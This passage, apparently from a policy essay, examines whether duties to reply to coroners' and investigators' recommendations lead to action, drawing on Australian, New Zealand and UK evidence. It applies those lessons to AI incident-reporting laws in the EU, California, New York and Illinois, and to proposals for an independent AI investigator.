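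The voluntary code of practice for these models gives the details. A developer that signs it promises a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Those regular updates are better than anything coroners can require. The report should include the developer's analysis of the cause and anything it recommends that the AI Office do. So the code provides for recommendations after an incident, but the company makes them to the government.

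American states have asked for less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The office reviews the reports and will publish anonymized summaries each year. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a developer that breaks the law.

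New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. None of the three state laws appears to provide for an independent investigation or require anyone to answer recommendations.

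| Law | Who investigates? | Who may recommend or order? | Who must reply? | Who verifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, in cooperation with the national authority | The national authority can order | The provider must report and cooperate | The national authority, if it chooses |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | The developer, though the Commission can evaluate the model | The Commission can order | The developer must report and answer the Commission's requests | The Commission, if it chooses |
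| California SB 53 | No independent body | Nobody recommends; courts can impose penalties for breaking the law | Nobody, beyond the first report | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | No independent body | Nobody recommends; the state can seek fines | Nobody, beyond the first report | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | No independent body | Nobody recommends | Nobody, beyond the first report | Yearly auditors from 2028, but not of incident recommendations in particular |

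The first column is the most worrying because in every row the developer is left to investigate itself, or nobody has to investigate at all. In Lea's research on hospitals, nearly two thirds of the recommendations he could rank from hospitals' own investigations were weak, which gives some idea of what to expect when developers investigate themselves. A developer that examines its own failure will be tempted to blame an unusual prompt or a careless customer, and no outsider would have the logs needed to dispute this.

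The European orders have a related problem. The Commission must know why an incident happened before it can require the right fix, and its main source will often be the company's own account. It can evaluate the model, but an evaluation months later may not reproduce what the system did with the tools and permissions it had at the time. The FAA can order an airline to replace a part because independent investigators have usually examined the wreckage first.

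State penalties do even less for follow-through. They punish a developer for failing to report an incident, so a developer that reports on time and changes nothing has probably fully complied with the incident provisions. Like the duty to reply to a coroner, the reporting duty doesn't require any change, and it is weaker because the developer doesn't have to say what it will do next.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

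*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that the United States create an independent agency to find the root cause of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations based on the evidence. The proposal draws partly on transport, where CSET found that investigative boards help turn accidents into better safety measures.

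Most of CSET's plan concerns reporting, with compulsory, voluntary and public channels feeding one standard system. Its executive summary gives the agency no power to issue orders, which fits the American model, but it also omits what follows a recommendation in that model: a deadline for the developer to answer, someone to grade the answer, and a regulator to take over if the developer refuses. These steps would matter more for AI than for aviation, since the United States has no equivalent of the FAA for AI models. An agency that copied only the NTSB's investigations would be in much the same position as an English coroner.

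The Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, has a smaller plan for Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a "sandbox" that exempts selected AI companies from certain rules while the state watches how their products perform. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework by Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the academy, under which officials, developers and industry experts would jointly investigate harm caused by these products. Sipics modelled it on aviation and health care, and wants it to focus on causes and prevention rather than enforcement. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

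Follow-through would depend mainly on publicity, and Sipics argues that transparency is probably the best way to spread the practice. Coroners' experience suggests that this view is too hopeful.

Utah has a stronger option. Companies are in the sandbox because they want an exemption, so the office could renew it only for those that had carried out the recommendations or given a good reason not to. This would hardly need a new enforcement power. But the office that chose the company and granted the exemption would also be investigating whether the exemption had been a mistake, which is the problem Congress identified in 1974. Somebody else should probably lead the inquiry.

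Existing investigators could also take on some AI incidents without waiting for a new agency. HSSIB announced in September 2026 that it was looking into ambient voice technology in hospitals, AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes. It already knows how hospitals work and is separate from their regulators. It can't order a hospital or a software company to change anything, so if its recommendations are expensive, a regulator will have to decide whether to require them.

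## Whether reply duties and tracking increase implementation

Where no regulator steps in, an investigator like HSSIB can do little more than write letters. People who think a published reply is enough and those who want someone to chase replies both assume that asking an organisation what it did makes it more likely to act, but the organisation might only become more likely to reply. Researchers have measured how often recipients carry out coroners' recommendations in places with and without a reply duty. Comparing these rates might seem to show whether the duty helps.

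### Do Australian states with a reply law do better?

In 1991 a royal commission into Aboriginal deaths in custody called on Australian governments to make agencies respond to coroners. Almost two decades later only a handful of jurisdictions had done so, according to UNSW's *Time to act on Aboriginal deaths* (2009). In 2008 the law professor Ray Watterson, with Penny Brown and John McKenzie of the Aboriginal Legal Service, published a study of 484 recommendations from 185 coroners' cases in every state and territory except Queensland. Civil Liberties Australia's *Coronial inquests should be saving lives* gives the rates they found. The reply rules in this table come from the Queensland Ombudsman's *The Coronial Recommendations Project* (2006).

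| Place | Who had to reply | Recommendations carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory | Custodial agencies, after deaths in custody | 70% |
| Northern Territory | Government agencies and police, after any death | 65% |
| South Australia | Ministers, after deaths in custody | 52% |
| Western Australia | Nobody | 50% |
| New South Wales | Nobody | 48% |
| Tasmania | Nobody | 41% |
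| Victoria | Nobody | 27% |

The three places with some kind of reply law have the three highest rates. If the laws made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 35. This is probably the best statistical evidence that reply duties work, but it is weak.

South Australia was only two points ahead of Western Australia. South Australia's law, like the Australian Capital Territory's, applied only to deaths in custody, but the study also covered deaths in the wider community. So the laws can't have produced much of the difference unless custody cases made up a large share of the recommendations in those two jurisdictions.

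The Northern Territory is a better test because its agencies had to answer every recommendation within three months. But governments that pass such a law may already take coroners more seriously than others do. According to Crikey, Peter Toyne, the Attorney-General behind the Territory's law, told its coroner he was the only politician in its parliament who had read the royal commission's reports from cover to cover. A government with Toyne in it would probably have carried out more recommendations than most even without a reply duty. The Territory's government is also small, so a coroner's letter passes through fewer offices where it could get lost.

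The duty didn't solve everything there either. When the coroner, Greg Cavanagh, investigated a series of petrol-sniffing deaths, a witness called the government's responses to coroners' recommendations on the subject "pathetic", and Cavanagh wrote that he could not disagree. He still supported a national reply duty because he thought it gave families and coroners confidence that sensible recommendations would get a proper response.

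The implementation rates themselves are also uncertain. Watterson's team wrote to several hundred organisations, but Sutherland and colleagues point out that the published study doesn't report how many or what kind, or how the team decided that a recommendation had been carried out. The team classed 18% of the responses nationally as unknown. McDonald and colleagues note that some government authorities could not tell the team whether they had implemented a recommendation.

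### Victoria before and after the duty

Victoria introduced its reply duty in November 2009, after Watterson's study and before the survey by Sutherland and colleagues. Victorian organisations had accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part in the earlier study, and had implemented 37% in the later one. At first glance, these figures suggest that nearly three years of required replies led to no extra action.

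But Watterson's team could not establish what had happened to another 34% of the Victorian recommendations. The rate before the duty was therefore between 39%, if organisations had carried out none of those, and 73%, if they had carried out all of them. Civil Liberties Australia's figure for Victoria is lower, at 27%, perhaps because it leaves out recommendations that organisations accepted only in part.

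The implementation rate after the duty began is equally uncertain, because it depends on how one counts the 59 overtaken recommendations, where the action had another cause.

- As a share of all 164 recommendations, the 60 that recipients implemented come to 37%.
- Leaving out the overtaken ones gives 60 of 105, or 57%.
- Counting the overtaken ones as done gives 119 of 164, or 73%.

Someone could therefore use published figures to argue either that the duty worked, by comparing 27% with 73%, or that it backfired, by comparing 73% with 37%.

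The 57% figure is the most sensible one for judging a reply duty, because it covers only cases where the recipient still had something to do when the recommendation arrived. The earlier study's categories don't allow the same calculation for Victoria before 2009.

The duty to reply may also have changed the measurement of implementation. An organisation that has to reply within three months will usually keep a record of what it decided, so a researcher who asks a year later gets an answer. Some outcomes that would have been unknown are then counted as implemented, and the measured rate rises even if organisations do nothing differently.

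### New Zealand, with no duty

The closest comparison is with New Zealand, where the Law Commission proposed in 2000 that agencies should have to report to their minister within three months, but the Coroners Act of 2006 left this out. Jennifer Moore and Mark Henaghan of the University of Otago studied recommendations made between July 2007 and June 2012, and interviewed 79 organisations. *Better Govt reforms needed for NZ coronial system* (New Zealand Law Foundation and University of Otago, 2015) reports that these organisations had implemented 31% of the recommendations they received, had already taken action on 49% and had rejected 20%.

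The Victorian survey used nearly the same three categories at nearly the same time, so the two sets of results can be compared.

| Way of counting | Victoria, with a reply duty | New Zealand, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, out of all recommendations | 37% | 31% |
| Implemented, leaving out overtaken ones | 57% | 61% |
| Implemented or overtaken | 73% | 80% |

Victoria is ahead on the first count and behind on the other two, but none of these gaps is strong evidence of a real difference. The Victorian survey covered only 164 recommendations, so chance alone could easily move its 37% by seven points in either direction. The New Zealand figures come from interviews, in which people may be less willing to admit a refusal than in a confidential online survey. Medical Xpress' *Study finds "systemic" problems and under-resourcing in NZ coronial system* (2014) reports that 309 individuals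 and organisations had received recommendations, so the 79 that gave interviews may not be typical.

Still, if a reply duty had a very large effect, it should show up somewhere in this table, and it doesn't. An effect of five or ten points could easily exist without being visible there.

Moore and Henaghan nevertheless recommended a reply duty for both public and private organisations, with the Chief Coroner publishing a summary that comments on the adequacy of the replies. Moore called the government's decision to leave the duty out of its reforms "inconsistent with the empirical evidence". That is too strong, because the organisations said they had rejected only a fifth of recommendations. Even if a duty reversed every rejection, it couldn't raise the total by more than 20 percentage points. If the organisations exaggerated their compliance, there is more room for improvement, but then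 the study's rates are a poor basis for any conclusion about a duty.

According to Scoop, all of the coroners in her study and all but two of the 79 organisations supported a reply duty, provided that other improvements came with it. These included more training and support for coroners, and a system for compiling their findings. With such wide support, a reply duty wouldn't need to achieve very much to be worthwhile.

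### What happened when an ombudsman asked

Queensland had no reply duty when its ombudsman, David Bevan, investigated what state agencies had done about recommendations from 72 inquest reports in 2002 and 2003. He sent the recommendations to the heads of 23 agencies, and all of them answered. Some agencies had received recommendations from several inquests, so there were 105 answers. The agencies reported full implementation in 46 answers (44%), partial implementation in 17 (16%) and no implementation in 42 (40%).

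Sutherland and colleagues give the share fully or partly implemented as 68%, which would be close to Victoria's 73%, but the Queensland ombudsman's own figures add up to 60%. Even that is hard to compare with Victoria's figure. The ombudsman didn't separate action taken before a recommendation from action taken after it, so the 60% probably includes some recommendations that had been overtaken by earlier action. But some agencies said they hadn't implemented a recommendation because they had already done something more suitable. Queensland counted those responses as failures, though Victoria might have counted some of them as overtaken.

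The review is more useful for showing how often recommendations failed to reach agencies. In 24 of the 105 answers, the agency had never received the recommendation from the coroner. In about 20 of those, it first learned of the recommendation from the ombudsman's letter. These cases therefore account for at most 20 of the 42 answers that reported no implementation. In the rest, the agency knew about the recommendation but didn't carry it out, most often because it thought the coroner had been badly informed.

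The letters also led to action. One coroner had recommended a lower speed limit at the site of a fatal crash, but the local council learned of this only from the ombudsman's letter. The council rejected the lower limit as inconsistent with how Queensland sets speed limits, but it improved the sight lines at the junction. In another case, a coroner had asked for a review of the national standard for "snatch straps", which drivers use to pull out bogged vehicles. The recommendation had gone to a federal department, so Queensland's Office of Fair Trading didn't know about it. When the ombudsman's letter arrived, the office immediately began investigating the straps' advertised strength and the warnings sold with them.

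These are only two anecdotes, but they are better evidence of cause and effect than any of the rates, because it is clear what prompted each agency and when. They support the fairly narrow claim that asking about a recommendation works when the recipient has never seen it. A coroner could achieve much of the same effect by making sure the recommendation arrives. Since December 2003, Queensland's law has required coroners to send recommendations to the minister and the head of the agency concerned. A reply duty adds a safeguard, because somebody can notice when no answer comes.

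Asking for a reply probably has much less effect on a recipient that has read the recommendation and dislikes it. In a 2002 case, a Queensland coroner investigating a young child's drowning recommended that inspectors check home swimming pools every two years. The agencies assessed the idea but had done nothing to implement it when the ombudsman reported in 2006. A compulsory reply would have made them explain why, which the child's family might have valued, but it seems unlikely to have led them to pay for inspectors.

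The ombudsman wanted a duty to reply within six months and offered to monitor the responses himself. The State Coroner agreed with both ideas. The head of the justice department objected to the monitoring, arguing that the decision to implement a recommendation was a matter of government policy. The ombudsman answered that he would examine only whether agencies had properly considered the recommendations and would leave ministers' decisions alone.

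The government eventually began publishing its own yearly responses. In the third, from 2010, the Queensland Department of Justice and Attorney-General hoped families would take comfort from knowing that the government had considered the recommendations and "in most cases, adopted" them. "Most" is consistent with the 60% that the ombudsman had found before the yearly responses began. In January 2025 the state still had no legal duty to reply, but an administrative arrangement required agencies to report publicly on what they had done, according to the Queensland Law Handbook. To find out whether the change made a difference, somebody would have to ask agencies the ombudsman's 2006 questions again about later recommendations.

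### Why Ontario would be hard to compare

Ontario shows another way an implementation rate can mislead. The Queensland ombudsman reported in 2006 that an Ontario coroner who could choose whether to hold an inquest, and who thought the facts fairly clear, could invite the organisations involved to an informal conference. An organisation could agree there to take certain measures, and many preferred this to giving evidence before a coroner's jury.

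If this works, the easy cases never reach an inquest. The jury's recommendations then go mostly to organisations that wouldn't agree to anything beforehand, which will probably implement fewer of them. Ontario could therefore prevent more deaths than its neighbours but have a lower implementation rate. The conference also suggests that a coroner's most effective way to get changes made may be the inquest itself, which a reply duty doesn't affect.

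### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would need a fair comparison group, and the easiest way to get one is to introduce a duty in stages. Suppose a country without a reply duty decides to adopt one. It sorts the likely recipients into four groups, draws lots for the order, and brings one group under the duty every six months. During the first 18 months, researchers can compare the recipients that have to reply with those that don't yet. Both have the same coroners, newspapers and government budgets. Because the order is random, the keenest organisations can't all go first, which removes the difficulty with the Northern Territory.

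The duty to reply should be randomly assigned by recipient rather than by coroners' district. A national health body gets recommendations from many districts, so assigning by district would require it to reply to some recommendations but not others.

The same design would work for tracking. England and Wales already have a reply duty, so an office could start by following up the promises of a random half of recipients, then add the rest after two years.

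Someone other than the recipient would have to establish the results. Inspectors could visit without knowing which group an organisation was in, look for the new equipment or revised protocol, and check purchase orders and minutes to see whether the work began before the recommendation arrived. This would distinguish implemented recommendations from overtaken ones much more reliably than asking a manager to remember, and would leave far fewer unknowns.

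The researchers would also need to check whether a reply duty changes what coroners recommend. If coroners respond to the duty by asking for easier things, the implementation rate will rise but nobody will be safer. People who don't know which recommendations came with a reply duty should therefore grade how much each one demands.

Finally, the study should measure the hazard. For the swimming pool recommendation, the paperwork outcome is whether the agency replied, and the action is whether inspectors now visit every two years. The hazard is the share of home pools that a toddler can get into. Researchers could estimate it by visiting a few hundred pools. Drownings would be the most direct measure, but any one study would usually record too few to detect a change. If replies and inspections both increased while the share of unsafe pools stayed the same, the duty would have increased activity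 without making pools safer.

Coroners make enough recommendations for a study to be feasible. Researchers would need about 380 recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in implementation from 37% to 47%, and somewhat more because several often go to the same organisation. Victorian coroners made 239 in a recent year, so they would take over three years to make enough. New Zealand's coroners made 1,644 in the five years that Moore and Henaghan studied, and at that rate they would make enough in two and a half years.

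Nobody seems to have run a trial of reply duties. McDonald and colleagues searched medical, policy and legal databases up to March 2024 and found no articles on whether coroners' recommendations are effective. Nine of the 11 studies they included were about implementation instead. They weren't searching specifically for trials of reply duties, so they could have missed one.

Cost is part of the explanation. Moore and Henaghan's project cost $138,000 and relied mostly on interviews, and sending inspectors to hundreds of organisations would cost far more. But the staggered start costs almost nothing, and a government can't add it once the duty has begun. Victoria put all of its recipients under the duty at once in 2009, so it lost the comparison that could have shown whether the duty worked.

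## What repeated warnings show

Without a trial like that, people often judge follow-through by whether coroners repeat their warnings. If a coroner warned a department about a hazard in 2021 and other coroners were still warning it in 2025, the department may have ignored the advice, rejected it for good reason, or started on a remedy that takes years. Coroners may also be examining more deaths, or looking harder for a hazard they have recently learned about, so the number of reports could rise while the hazard shrinks.

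The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A department that ignores coroners needs pressure, but if it is waiting for a new law, Parliament needs to act faster.

### How 34 reports became 65 warnings

Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives*, published in October 2025, reports that coroners had raised concerns with three government departments at least 65 times since 2019 about online forums that encourage suicide and a toxic substance that one of the forums promotes. The foundation, a suicide prevention charity, worked with bereaved families and a survivor. Its report linked the substance to at least 133 UK deaths, based on a pharmacologist's analysis of toxicology results. The foundation's *Campaign Against Pro-Suicide Forums* has since raised the figure to at least 164.

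The foundation searched the Preventable Deaths Tracker's database using 12 terms and found more than 1,000 prevention reports. Its researchers screened these against criteria they had agreed beforehand and kept 47 about deaths directly connected to the substance or the forums. Of those, 40 raised a concern about the substance, the forums or both. Coroners had sent 34 of the 40 to at least one of the Home Office, the health department and the department responsible for online safety.

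Some of the 34 reports went to two or three departments, so there were 43 deliveries in all. Within each delivery, the foundation counted the forums and the substance as separate warnings, which brings the total to 65. One report from December 2023 raised both hazards with all three departments, so it counts six times.

This way of counting concerns is defensible but easy to misread. BBC News' *Bereaved families call for inquiry into government response to suicide websites* describes 65 warnings as being about the main forum and similar ones, but 31 of them were about the substance.

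The count also overstates how many separate chances the departments had to act. Eight of the reports went to the Home Office on 23 May 2025, apparently from one coroner. Each raised both hazards, so they account for 16 of the 65 warnings. The Home Office learned that day that the coroner thought the danger was continuing in eight cases, but it had only one more occasion to respond.

The count is too low in another way. The 47 reports came from only 27 of the 74 coroner areas in England and Wales, and heavy redaction probably hid others from the search. Leigh Day's *Bereaved families and survivors call for public inquiry* (2025) adds that some coroners refused to consider how the person got the substance or what they had been doing online. Leigh Day is a law firm that represents seven of the families, so it has an interest in the argument, but the foundation had heard of similar refusals.

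### What the departments replied

Coroners sent the 40 reports to government departments and other large public bodies 60 times in total. By September 2025, 39 replies were on the judiciary's website. The foundation calls this "desperately low", though it accepts that some replies may not have been uploaded yet.

Almost every reply about the forums pointed to the same legislation. Early replies cited the government's plans for an online safety law, later ones cited the bill, and those from late 2023 on cited the Online Safety Act, which makes websites responsible for protecting people in the UK from illegal content. A coroner who wrote in April 2019 was referred to plans for a law that nobody could enforce until March 2025. Departments often reused a template. The foundation describes many replies as placeholders, which seems fair.

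The departments seem to have acted on the advice slowly rather than ignored it, since they agreed with the coroners and eventually did what they had said they would. But six years is a long time when people are dying, and in their replies the departments mentioned little else they were doing about the forums in the meantime.

The replies about the substance listed more activity, including working groups, monitoring and help for sellers to follow the rules. In April 2021 the health department wrote that it had already made "significant progress" in limiting availability. The foundation found 15 later reports about deaths connected to the substance.

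In January 2025 the department said it had no concrete evidence that deaths had increased since it set up its main working group. The foundation doubts this, and the prevention reports can't settle the argument. Sorted by date of death, they cover 14 deaths linked to the substance in 2020 and no more than six in any later year, which fits the department's account. But inquests into later deaths may not have finished, and many deaths never lead to a report. Sorted by date of writing, the reports about the substance peaked in 2025 at nine, eight of them from that one day in May.

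The Home Office is harder to excuse, because it is responsible for the law on poisons and did not have to wait for the Online Safety Act. In 2024 it told the inquest into the death of 22-year-old Hannah Aitken that the poisons law was aimed at terrorism and that preventing suicide was not one of its policy aims. The coroner found that government departments needed to take responsibility for the risk. In three replies between February and July 2025, the Home Office accepted that it might need to do more.

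In October 2026 the Home Office proposed stricter controls that would require people to have a licence to acquire or import the substance. A coroner had first warned the department in January 2021. The consultation is only the first step towards changing the law. The proposal makes it very unlikely that the coroners had simply given bad advice, but it doesn't show that their reports persuaded the Home Office, because the families had by then been campaigning publicly for more than a year.

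### What Ofcom could and couldn't do

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. In February 2024, it told a London coroner that the Act's new duties were not yet in force and set out a timetable for them (Ofcom, 2024). It had contacted the main forum, which announced that it would block UK users, but by the end of January people in the UK could reach the site again. In May 2025, Ofcom told a coroner in Swansea that the duties had become enforceable on 17 March and that it had opened an investigation into the forum three weeks later (Ofcom, 2025).

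Coroners sent Ofcom six reports that raised concerns about forums. The first was written the day before the Act became law, and the last was written five days before the duties took effect on 17 March 2025. The reports are therefore not evidence that Ofcom failed to use its powers. Any criticism has to rest on what Ofcom did after that date, which the count of warnings doesn't cover.

Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) records that the forum blocked UK users again in July 2025. In October Ofcom said the block had reduced the risk and that it might reconsider how much priority to give the case. The foundation was appalled, and it had a point, since the earlier block had not lasted. Three weeks later the charity Samaritans showed Ofcom that people in the UK could still reach a copy of the site at another address, and Ofcom made the investigation a priority.

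In May 2026, 13 months after opening the case, Ofcom (2026) fined the forum's provider £950,000 and prepared to ask a court to order internet companies to block the site. The provider then closed the gap Ofcom had identified. In July Ofcom (2026) said it had no legal options left, because it can seek a court order only while a site is breaking the rules. Major search engines have removed links to the forum, but Ofcom accepts that the block does not keep everyone out. The provider, based in the United States, had not paid the fine.

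In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's director of online safety, Griffiths (2026), suggested strengthening the law by letting Ofcom seek orders against sites that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again, or that haven't paid their fines. By then Ofcom had fined 11 providers a total of more than £7 million, and two of them had paid £135,000 between them. This is sobering for people who want a regulator that can give orders. The coroners' warnings did eventually reach one, but its orders worked poorly on a company with no need to do business in the country.

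The families also want a public inquiry. Leigh Day argues that inquests can't examine whether the regulations are adequate or recommend meaningful change. This slightly overstates the limits, as the coroner at Aitken's inquest did hear evidence about the poisons law. But no coroner could make ministers explain five years of decisions across several departments. The families first asked for an inquiry in October 2025. The government would not say whether it would consider one, and replied that sites which failed to protect users from illegal content would face "robust enforcement". Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, later refused. In September 2026 the families asked his successor, Andy Burnham. An inquiry could establish who decided to leave the controls on the substance unchanged, and why, but someone would still have to follow up its recommendations.

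### Quad bikes in Australia

Repeated warnings about quad bikes ended in a binding rule. These four-wheeled vehicles, common on Australian farms, can roll over and crush the rider. In 2015 a Queensland coroner examined nine quad bike deaths together, and coroners in New South Wales and Tasmania also held joint inquests. Their recommendations concerned helmets, training, keeping children off adult-sized bikes, and better evidence on how to protect riders in a rollover.

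In 2017 the national consumer regulator began its own investigation and then advised the government to regulate the bikes themselves. The government made the Consumer Goods (Quad Bikes) Safety Standard in October 2019. Since October 2020, sellers have had to display the angle at which each bike starts to tip. Since October 2021, new general-use bikes have also had to meet a minimum stability standard and carry a protective frame meant to stop the bike from crushing the rider.

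The coroners' joint inquests probably helped, though doctors and farmers' groups had also campaigned for the same thing. It is much harder for a manufacturer to blame nine deaths on careless riders than one. The hazard also suited regulation, because it was physical and one regulator was responsible for the product. The standard carried out only part of what the coroners wanted, since it does not cover helmets or training.

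The effect of Australia's quad bike standard on deaths is hard to measure. In the years before the standard, about 16 people a year died in quad bike accidents. With numbers that small, chance alone could easily produce a year with eight deaths or one with 24. The standard covers only new bikes, and farmers keep old ones for years. Several large manufacturers also stopped selling quad bikes in Australia rather than fit the required frames, so any fall in deaths may be partly due to farmers buying a different kind of vehicle.

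### Finding the repeats

Counting repeated warnings requires first deciding which reports are about the same hazard. The foundation did this by reading the reports, which is slow but allowed for some judgement. Coroners or officials had often removed the name of the substance before publication, so the researchers identified it from other details, such as its legitimate uses or a recipient's reply. A search for the name would have missed those reports.

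Scraping the judiciary's website is much faster, and it collects enough detail to count the 15 reports the Home Office has received, but not enough to tell that 14 of them concern the same substance.

Language models can now help with reading prevention reports. In 2025, Sam Osian and colleagues tested PFD Toolkit, an open-source program that uses a language model to sort the reports. They used it to find reports about suicides of people aged 18 or under. The program found 72, while the Office for National Statistics had found 37 by hand. Clinicians who checked a sample of 144 reports without seeing the program's answers agreed with it on 91%.

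Finding repeats is harder than finding reports on a topic, because the program has to compare reports with each other. The 654 reports that coroners sent in 2025 make more than 213,000 possible pairs. Wrongly matching 1% of them would produce over 2,000 false repeats. Comparing only reports with the same recipient would remove most of these, and a person could then read the remaining matches.

### A test for a repeat warning

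A repeat warning is good evidence of failure only if it concerns the same hazard, goes to the same recipient, and comes after the date by which the recipient promised to act. Suppose coroners warn three hospitals in January 2025 that their trolley brakes can fail, and each hospital promises to replace them by the end of September.

Hospital A replaces the brakes on time but gets four more reports by August, all about patients who died before January. Hospital B does nothing, and in 2026 gets a second report, about a patient who died in November 2025. Hospital C also does nothing, but by luck nobody else has died.

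| Hospital | Reports received | Repeats in a raw count | Repeats that meet the test | Brakes replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The only hospital that fixed its trolleys looks the worst on the raw count. The test corrects that, but it still misses Hospital C, because a coroner's report requires a death and only someone who checked the brakes would find the problem there.

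Many recipients don't promise a date, so a tracker could use the 56-day reply deadline instead and count a new warning only if the deadline for the previous one had passed. On that basis, the 14 reports about the substance that the Home Office received between January 2021 and July 2025 count as one first warning and five repeats. Fifty-six days is far too short to change the law, so the early repeats prove little. The fifth came more than four years after the first warning, which should have been enough time to change it.

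Five of the 13 later reports concerned people who had died before the Home Office received its first warning, so nothing it did in response could have saved them. The other eight people died afterwards.

A warning counts as repeated only if it goes to the same recipient, which creates a loophole. The foundation found that departments often named one another as the body responsible. If the health department passes a coroner's concern to the Home Office and a coroner then writes to the Home Office about it, that counts as a first warning. A tracker should treat two departments as one recipient whenever one passes a concern to the other.

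### Are coroners copying one another?

Some copying happens between coroners. About a fifth of the New Zealand recommendations that Jennifer Moore studied were identical to others, and the same passage about the guidance for sellers appears in eight of the reports to the Home Office. A recipient might therefore object that repeated warnings show only that coroners read each other's reports.

When coroners copy wording from an earlier report, the repetition doesn't strengthen the case for a particular remedy. If the first coroner misunderstood the guidance, the next seven reports repeat the mistake. But each report follows an inquest into a different death, and the 47 reports in the foundation's study came from 37 coroners. A later report can strengthen the case for a remedy if it contains something new.

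Williams (2025), the coroner in *Stella LeClaire*, told the Home Office and the health department in a December 2025 report that coroners in other areas had sent similar reports in the previous five years. He added that, according to new information from the toxicology service his court uses, coroners in six areas had been asking it to test for the substance more often since 2021. He had obtained a specialist blood test himself so that there would be direct evidence of the cause of death if anyone ever prosecuted the supplier.

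Even this evidence is ambiguous, because coroners may be asking for more tests only after hearing of the substance. Williams suggested that the Chief Coroner might consider guidance on whether to test routinely. If coroners tested routinely, they would probably identify more of these deaths and send more reports, even in a year when fewer occurred.

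## Whether the coroners' evidence applies to AI developers

Most of the warnings about suicide forums went to government departments, but coroners have also written directly to technology companies. These reports are few and mainly about social media and gambling, so they can't show how AI developers in general would behave. They are still the closest comparison available because these companies, like AI developers, run automated systems, keep the evidence on their own servers and often have their headquarters abroad.

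### What the social media companies replied

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in November 2017. Almost five years later, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death. His *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* raised six concerns with the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. Walker went further than coroners in England usually may by recommending that the government consider new laws and an independent regulator, but he only invited the companies to consider regulating themselves.

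The judiciary's page on the case, *Molly Russell* (Walker, 2022), has replies from all five recipients. Meta's *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022) is dated two days before the deadline. Twitter's *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2023) came two months after the deadline, with the coroner's permission.

| Walker's concern | Meta's answer for Instagram | Twitter's answer |
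|---|---|---|
| Children and adults share a platform, and content is not specific to age | No separate platform, but different settings for teenagers | No separate platform, because adults can support teenagers in distress |
| Nobody verifies age at sign-up | Users enter a date of birth, and must prove their age if they later change it from under 18 to adult | Users enter a date of birth, and must show identification to appeal if it blocks them |
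| Algorithms supply content together with adverts | Nearly every large website ranks content, and Instagram tries not to recommend sensitive material | Most online services use algorithms, and Twitter hides sensitive content from under-18s |
| Parents can't see or control what a child views, or link accounts | Supervision tools already exist | A guide shows parents how to manage a child's account |

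The two letters almost entirely describe tools that the companies already had or were testing. Under the definitions used for the Victorian survey, most of this action would count as "overtaken", which is unsurprising after five years. Both companies gave little indication of when they would do anything new. Meta hoped to launch some features in the UK "soon", and Twitter was examining "a range of projects".

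Molly's father, Ian Russell, criticised the companies' "business as usual" approach, according to LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths 'underwhelming'* (2023). The Molly Rose Foundation, the charity set up in her name, agreed. In *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report*, it questioned whether the companies were even trying to comply with the existing code on children's data.

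They were right that the replies promised very little. But Twitter did give a reason for rejecting separate platforms, which was that teenagers on their own might be less able to respond well when a friend posts about a crisis. Readers can dispute that reason, whereas a letter that takes no position gives them nothing to dispute. Twitter also pointed out that it had no official role in the inquest and so couldn't consider the evidence. Many Victorian recipients had the same problem.

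### An algorithm that missed a gambler in trouble

Luke Ashton, 40, often gambled for almost the whole day in the weeks before he died. In June 2023 his inquest concluded that he died as a result of a gambling disorder and a lack of meaningful intervention by the betting company Betfair. According to Leigh Day, his family's solicitors, Betfair's algorithm had not flagged him as a problem gambler because his behaviour was not exceptional enough. The coroner was concerned that Betfair seemed to judge its responsibilities only by industry and regulatory standards, rather than by best practice.

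This hazard resembles those in many AI incidents, because nothing had visibly broken. The algorithm screened for exceptional gamblers, and Ashton wasn't one by its measure. The court learned that the measure was a bad one from David Forrest, an expert in interpreting gambling records, who went through the data. He testified that Betfair should have identified Ashton as high risk in early 2021 and considered restricting or closing his account. During that time, Betfair increased his free bet as a reward for betting more.

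Cartwright (2023) addressed the prevention report in *Luke Ashton* to the Gambling Commission, the culture secretary and Betfair's parent company, Flutter. In its *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2023), sent on Betfair's behalf one day before the deadline, Flutter assured the coroner that the company "takes customer safety extremely seriously". The Gambling Commission's *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths* (2023) is dated the day of the deadline.

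The Commission later decided not to take action against Betfair. Leigh Day's *Gambling reform campaigner Annie Ashton files legal challenge to Gambling Commission's decision* reports that Ashton's widow asked the High Court for permission to challenge the decision. Betfair and the Commission had both replied on time, but his widow still had to follow up.

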